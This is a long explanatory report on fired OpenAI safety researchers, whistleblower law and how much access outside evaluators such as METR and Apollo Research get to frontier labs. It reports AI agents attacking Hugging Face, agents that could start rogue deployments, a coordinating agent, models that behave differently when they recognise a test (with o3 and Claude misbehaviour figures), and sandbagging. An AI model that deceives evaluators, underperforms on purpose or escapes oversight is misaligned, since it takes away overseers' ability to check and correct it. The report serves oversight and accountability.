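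On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside it, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. In a passage that Zvi quotes, they also asked for written rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

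The researchers' requests were modest, since they didn't ask for their jobs back or for OpenAI to stop training a model. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out," according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

OpenAI's research leaders responded publicly the next day, saying that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. Financial Express printed the whole statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The statement does not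 identify the information or the person who received it. OpenAI also told the broadcaster NPR, whose article KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The statement also doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, although the letter was addressed to it. Two of the dismissed researchers had worked on the company's most serious known safety incident, and one had recently taken a safety proposal to a director. The committee, or a law firm reporting to it, could check the evidence without publishing any secrets. It isn't known whether the committee has done so.

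### The missing evidence

OpenAI hasn't publicly shown that any of the three gave a secret to an outsider, or said that it traced The Information's story to them. Its remarks about Wang are especially hard to interpret. If the company didn't object to her access to the executive's email, it must have objected to what she did with the contents or to something else. She says she shared nothing.

OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence. Describing the information could reveal more of it, and employers often keep personnel matters private to protect the people involved and to prepare for a lawsuit. Those reasons better explain why OpenAI's public statement was vague than why it didn't give the researchers a written one. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with specific concerns.

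The researchers haven't shown that they lost their jobs because of their views on safety. Korbak wrote only that he believed they did. There is also evidence against it. OpenAI had an actual leak to investigate, and its security staff also questioned people whom it isn't known to have fired. A security team would worry about disappearing messages whatever the senders' politics, although Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. Because some messages are gone, the researchers may be unable to prove that the chats were harmless.

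OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of criticism from them. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI had wanted to get rid of critics, it could have acted months earlier. But their advocacy had recently become more awkward for the company, because it concerned the design of future models and how much METR could see. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

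Both explanations may be true. Managers might have found a real breach of the rules and punished it more harshly because they saw the people involved as troublesome. Aschenbrenner alleged something like this in 2024. To test it, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal to communicate with outsiders or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed.

Soon after the dismissals, Zvi observed that most outsiders discussing them believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI had said nothing. The outsiders mostly judged the company by its record, including its handling of exit agreements. That record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but readers can infer little from it about what was on the phones.

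In February 2026, the Journal reported that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, presents the case as proof that the company ignores warnings for the sake of profit, but leaves out OpenAI's side. The company cited an allegation that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure had nothing to do with her warnings. As in the other cases, the warning came before the dismissal, but public information doesn't establish whether it was the reason.

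### Does the law protect a conversation with METR?

No American whistleblower law clearly protects a lab employee who takes a safety concern to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. METR isn't a government agency and had no authority over OpenAI's staff, so it isn't among the recipients listed in California's Labor Code 1102.5 or SB 53, and the proposed federal act wouldn't add it.

Korbak says OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR, so he didn't need a whistleblower law to permit the conversations. But that permission wouldn't by itself have protected him from dismissal, because Californian employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

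The researchers would probably have a better claim based on what they said inside the company. Balesni took his proposal to a director and a senior executive, and Korbak raised his worries about METR's access with colleagues. All three had safety jobs, so SB 53 probably covered them. They would have to show that they reported a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a court might see a proposal about future model designs as a policy argument. They would also have to show that they told someone with authority over them or with power to investigate.

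If a researcher overcame those obstacles and showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which could not meet it with a general reference to a breach of trust. None of the three is publicly known to have filed such a claim.

An employee could avoid much of this uncertainty by sending the same facts to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, and that his office encouraged "anyone with information relevant to this case" to contact it. Because the state alleges that OpenAI broke Californian law, an employee whose information supports that allegation should find it easier to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting lawbreaking.

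Bonta needs such people because OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, according to the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The state also says there that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, but the introduction doesn't mention the dismissals. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

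The law thus encourages a worried employee to take her evidence to a prosecutor rather than to the evaluator who might understand it best. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients, or a company could formally name one to receive concerns. Either change would meet part of the second demand in "A Right to Warn". The evaluator would need secure systems and clear limits on what it could pass on.

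### Critics who kept their jobs

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. They called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatories, including herself. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

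No lab is known to have dismissed anyone for signing. Wang lost her job about two months later, but she reports hearing a reason unrelated to the letter. A company would have found it very difficult to punish so many people at once, particularly when competitors would gladly have hired them. The letter also revealed no secrets. California law gives some protection by forbidding employers to use the threat of dismissal to control workers' political activity, which may include petitioning the government.

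Senior staff have also criticised their companies individually. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy nonprofit, accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his whole career by saying so (Fortune, 2025). He stayed at the company. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team and made him its "chief futurist", but no public evidence links this to his criticism. His case supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent, but it also shows that a senior employee thought mild public criticism might end his career.

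Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, found it alarming, and resigned days later. In a widely shared public warning, he said that some researchers in the field saw a real chance of their own systems destroying humanity. He later repeated the warning in testimony. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to a video that calls him a whistleblower. Anthropic isn't known to have sued him or threatened his equity.

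Coxon's experience is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats dissenters on its staff, because he had already left when he became famous. He was also mainly giving an opinion about the whole industry, which didn't require him to reveal a failed test or a secret design. A company can tolerate a critic more easily when its chief executive is about to agree with him. Coxon's position soon became respectable, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing after he resigned.

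### Are staff afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the letter made a similar claim. This is believable, but it comes from people in a dispute with the company, who would naturally hear most from colleagues who sympathised with them. The frightened employees haven't spoken publicly, which could mean that they are afraid to or that there are few of them.

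There are too few known cases to estimate how often labs retaliate. Outsiders don't know how many people at any lab raised a concern and got a good response, or how many received a poor review or lost an interesting project afterwards. Reporters cover dismissals at a famous company, but not quiet successes or minor punishments. The safety of the thousand signatories doesn't show that staff can speak freely either, since people who expected trouble could have decided not to sign.

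The cases suggest that lab staff are much safer voicing general opinions than sharing specific information. Staff have said publicly that AI may kill everyone, and have kept their jobs. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni got into trouble over their dealings with outside researchers, and in each case the company said or implied that they had shared too much. Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting what staff share. But to check a safety claim, an evaluator needs logs, test results and employees who will point out what the official summary omits. Fear of sharing information would therefore damage outside scrutiny even if staff continued to criticise their employers on social media.

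Fear may also spread among staff whether or not OpenAI's account is true. If the company had shown them that the three had passed on a trade secret, others could have avoided doing the same. Because it gave only a general reason, a cautious employee may decide to avoid METR altogether. Zvi argues that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's recommendations whatever it thought of them, so its staff will need evidence that is harder to fake, such as clear rules and critics whose careers keep going well.

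OpenAI has not cut off outside evaluators, which the researchers feared it might do. It has since said it ran a pilot with embedded staff from METR and Redwood Research, though METR said the company redacted some of the findings. METR has hired Greenblatt, which suggests it doesn't believe he leaked confidential information.

Anthropic has given its staff a clearer rule, which is to share information with METR's evaluators except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees can follow this rule without guessing what might get them fired. But Korbak and Balesni were most worried about architectures, because a new design could make a model's reasoning impossible to monitor.

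## How much must outside evaluators see to check a lab's safety claims?

An outside evaluator can check some claims about a model without seeing its architecture or speaking to anyone at the lab. For example, she needs only an account to test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen. But she would need access to the lab's records, and probably its staff, to find out whether executives ignored a failed test before releasing the chatbot.

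Labs have mostly given outside evaluators only enough access to check simple claims. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators could often only query a model, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work.

### From a chat window to the company's files

Evaluators who use only the released product can test whether its safeguards stop ordinary misuse, but not whether the underlying model would be harmless without them. Query limits may also leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics. And because the product is already out, a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

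A lab can instead let evaluators query an unreleased model with its safety filters switched off, or a helpful-only version of it. They can then test claims about what the model can do, such as the claim that it couldn't help someone build a biological weapon even if every safeguard failed. One dangerous answer can disprove that claim, but many harmless answers are weaker evidence for it, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and a more skilful team might have got dangerous answers from the same model.

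Evaluators who can read a model's raw reasoning text can sometimes tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove the model is safe.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. Evaluators might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives them more precise results from fewer queries. They might also train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed.

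White-box access lets outside evaluators examine and change a model's activations, the internal values it computes. They can look for a dangerous ability or tendency that never appears in the output. Researchers have used these methods successfully on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

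Even complete access to a model does not show evaluators how the company uses it, so they need other evidence. Training records show whether the lab filtered out dangerous material, and records of computing use can expose an undisclosed training run. Incident logs show whether safeguards have failed in practice. Release checklists and minutes help an auditor check whether executives followed their own policy, and interviews can reveal that staff routinely work around it. But the company writes the records and chooses which to hand over, so auditors need some way to find out what is missing.

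### One week to test a model

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun those that went wrong. A short evaluation that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that none exist. More documents won't help evaluators much if they have no time to read them.

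Longer tests can delay a release and take up more of the supervising staff's time. The lab may also keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one evaluators tested. A lab could reduce that problem by giving evaluators an early version for the longer tests and the final version for a shorter check.

### When a model recognises the test

More testing time doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this ability could make a deceptive model look harmless until after its release.

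The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about whether the model was being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers couldn't have run this experiment.

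Reading the reasoning text isn't enough either. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model mentioned being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, but its internal activity showed signs of unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. Using another technique, which turns internal activity into readable text, Anthropic found such signs 16 per cent of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test.

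Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get at least a model's raw reasoning text and activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train it further. Anthropic's own testers have suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research argues that when a lab's staff use this kind of tool, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the lab can show they don't need it.

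Apollo Research goes beyond its evidence when it says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested always affects the results of black-box tests. Measured rates of awareness vary widely, and the methods for detecting unspoken awareness could be wrong in either direction. Apollo Research also specialises in tests for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its case for giving outside evaluators the same access as a lab's own testers is much stronger. If the lab's testers had to look inside a model to support a safety claim, an outsider can't properly check that claim just by chatting with the model.

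### The model that nobody tested

Evaluators can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A lab has many models and versions, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even an excellent evaluation of OpenAI's next product could have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

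A model can also become riskier without any change to its weights, for example if an engineer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that seem safe separately can be dangerous in combination. And a lab may protect its public product well but store the weights on a poorly defended server. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the product's safeguards.

### Two scales for access and confidence

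Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to give meaning to the EU code's requirement that evaluators receive "appropriate" access.

- **AL1** covers queries to unreleased versions with and without safeguards, raw reasoning text, and basic information about training and safeguards. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** adds further training, word probabilities and a detailed description of the lab's own test methods. It might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
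- **AL3** adds activations, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It might suit a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but accept that the code can be read in other ways. Even AL1 requires 20 business days, so a one-week test does not meet it, however much the evaluators can see.

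Definitions of the access levels still vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts raw reasoning text in AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" should therefore also list what she saw.

The table sets out Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade confidence in an audit rather than access to a model. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026.

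| Level | Duration | Cost | What auditors take on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | The areas they sample are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
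| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or knows an undiscovered flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large research investments beginning soon after they wrote.

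### "This model poses low risk in internal use"

If a lab makes a safety claim about a new model that only its staff can use, the claim covers both what the model can do and what the staff let it do.

In an AAL-1 audit, a small team would query several versions of the model for a few weeks and test, for example, whether it could break into computer systems. The company would provide an organisation chart, written statements about training and interviews with a few key people. The auditors could report that they had found no evidence of a dangerous ability. But their report could cover very little about the model's internal use, because they would have to accept the company's word about which version the staff use, which systems it can reach and whether anyone monitors it.

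AAL-2 auditors would have months to repeat some of the lab's tests and check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. They could use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one the staff use. They would read incident records and ask people in several departments how they work with the model, which might reveal that a research team had given it permissions that the lab's policy forbids. If they found no such problem, they could say that the uses they examined had the promised controls, but a team outside their sample could still be running an unmonitored copy.

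At AAL-3, auditors could examine every model, interview anyone relevant and review major decisions as the company made them. A full account of computing use would expose any large training run that the company hadn't disclosed. The auditors could therefore reach a finding about the whole company and keep it up to date. If staff connected a model to a new system, the finding would lose its certified status until someone had reviewed the change. A very suspicious government might still refuse to rely on the finding, because the auditors would be assuming that nobody had compromised their monitoring.

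AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that government. Several separate teams would inspect buildings at short notice, check hardware for tampering and use records that nobody could alter without detection. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty and suggest it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level at which a director or regulator would learn much from an audit of a claim about internal use. Even AAL-4 wouldn't settle everything, because auditors with perfect access could still disagree about how much risk counts as "low", and they would still be limited by the field's poor understanding of why models behave as they do.

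### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Even access to a model's word probabilities can help someone work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several labs might accidentally carry one lab's methods to another, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards.

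Hurel and colleagues rate these risks for each kind of access in a matrix, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Access | Theft of the model | Help in rebuilding it | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading its internals, including weights | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
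| Changing its internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "indicative", and many of their real-world examples come from settings other than outside evaluation. Google supported the project. But the matrix helps developers and evaluators discuss a particular danger instead of arguing about "access" in general.

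Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals, including through further training, the riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues put further training in AL2, which they think is unlikely to create significant security risks. Both views are reasonable if the evaluator works on an isolated copy, because she can then change its behaviour without affecting the model customers use. A lab can also let her study activations through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Meta's researchers, by contrast, had received the model itself.

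Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Developers would build environments that block exports and make passwords expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for most of the other controls, including security training, reporting breaches promptly and destroying data afterwards.

Logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, one of their proposed controls, could undermine the evaluation, because a lab that watches every test can learn what the evaluators look for and train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

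The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should prove they can protect sensitive material before they receive it, and should get "only the minimum information necessary". An assessor who checks the lab's own tests may need its documents and enough model access to repeat those tests, while one who applies new methods typically needs more time with the model. The Forum also counts outside experts' help in designing a lab's internal tests as third-party assessment. This help can improve the tests, but it isn't an independent check on the lab's claims.

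The minimum-information rule works well for a narrow claim but badly when an evaluator is looking for a problem nobody has noticed, because she can't know in advance which file will reveal it. The Forum lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, so the company under examination largely decides what information is necessary. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

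Deeper access also takes up the time of engineers who know the systems. A company as rich as Anthropic could easily afford the audit fees, but it can't quickly hire more engineers with that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that lawyers don't negotiate every contract from scratch.

Even with good security, labs and evaluators will still disagree about whether evaluators should see some information. A locked room can stop an evaluator from taking a design away, but the lab must still decide whether to show it to her. Information that a company considers vital intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, a person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Model architectures, which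 Anthropic withholds from METR, are one example.

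## What do evaluators inside the labs get to see and publish?

In 2026 several frontier labs gave outside evaluators internal data and let them work in the labs' offices, and Anthropic gave one team access close to an employee's. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, did much of this work. Its evaluators saw far more than they had in earlier years, but several of their agreements let the lab remove any non-public information from the published report.

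### A pilot at four companies

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and explained how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust.

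Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval before it published. In the pilot, none of the four companies could block the public report, but each could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave without public notice if it hadn't yet approved any of its information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked the results.

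METR discloses the compromises it made to keep good relationships with the companies. It held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Dropping weak claims is normal caution, but a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the worst controls. However, a company that expected to come last could have refused to take part.

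METR has still published findings unfavorable to a lab. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the danger from models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. For a March review of another Anthropic report, METR read the full text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria, giving readers an outside opinion on what the company had withheld.

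### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to its offices. OpenAI set the scope, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The researchers could study how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. They couldn't study the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so they couldn't examine how the company had handled the early warnings.

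The researchers planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. After each of the first two visits, they told OpenAI about questions or gaps in the data, and the company invited them back. The extra time allowed them to correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. That agent was one of the main organisers of the others' work.

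OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state that, apart from redactions they describe in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, aware that the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

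METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such an investigation could have covered the training incidents that OpenAI ruled out.

### Promises in September, bargaining in October

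On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord, which lists independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't explain how it should work.

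In a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed, the evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation.

In private, the two companies sought much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having lab employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which evaluators could need a lab's consent to publish confidential information.

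Both companies disputed the account, though neither denied all of it. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that past evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but it described a right to remove any confidential fact from them as its standard practice.

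The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, according to METR's *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions give a lab good reason to worry less about METR's staff leaking secrets, but they don't address concerns about what METR will put in its report.

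### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, and it announced its agreement with METR a week later. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story on NDTV. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

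METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can comment publicly on a redaction, including to call it unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

METR's only known remedy is therefore to complain in public. If Anthropic removed a chart that METR considered vital, METR could announce that the redaction was wrong, but no outside body would decide the dispute. A complaint might embarrass a company that has just listed its shares, but it would be less effective if redactions became so routine that nobody paid attention.

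Anthropic puts outside evaluators in three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may criticise | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

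SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unfavourable review. The company says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with it, and that it may give SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. That is a fair reason to check a new evaluator's draft for errors and secrets, but Anthropic could do that without the power to block the whole review.

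Anthropic lists four requirements for evaluators: enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its own first tier does not meet the last requirement.

### What Anthropic removed in November

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models greatly speed up work on their successors, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

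METR's staff worked on these questions from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's passages in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

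METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was very uncertain and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

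Inside access changed the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR measured 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these since July. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

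Readers can check very little of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's team disagreed about some of it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

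Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

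McCandlish's argument is convincing for technical methods that a competitor could copy. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a government body could read it without publishing it. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

### Did the October terms apply?

The November assessment almost certainly wasn't covered by the agreement that Anthropic announced in October. McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded evaluations and was "separate" from them. The redaction terms also differ. METR says Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, whereas the October agreement allows redactions only in predefined categories. The assessment therefore shows only how Anthropic used the broader right.

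The October terms would have protected more of METR's evidence only if the predefined categories really are narrow. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, lists them as customer data, privileged material and model architecture. Much of what METR saw in the autumn, such as staff surveys and figures on training efficiency, doesn't obviously fit any of these. But Anthropic also said in October that information about computing power and training is too commercially sensitive to publish. If one of the categories covers that information, a similar assessment could lose much of the same evidence again.

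### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI began with a small pilot in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents. METR published the results on 22 October. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Three weeks inside is a big improvement on six days, but the pilot covered only one safeguard.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the announcements quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

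| Assessor | Assignment | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently, before publication |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
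| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor training and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some lessons |

None of these projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though they are useful and METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Goodfire's project is closer to helping the company than to auditing it. Zvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

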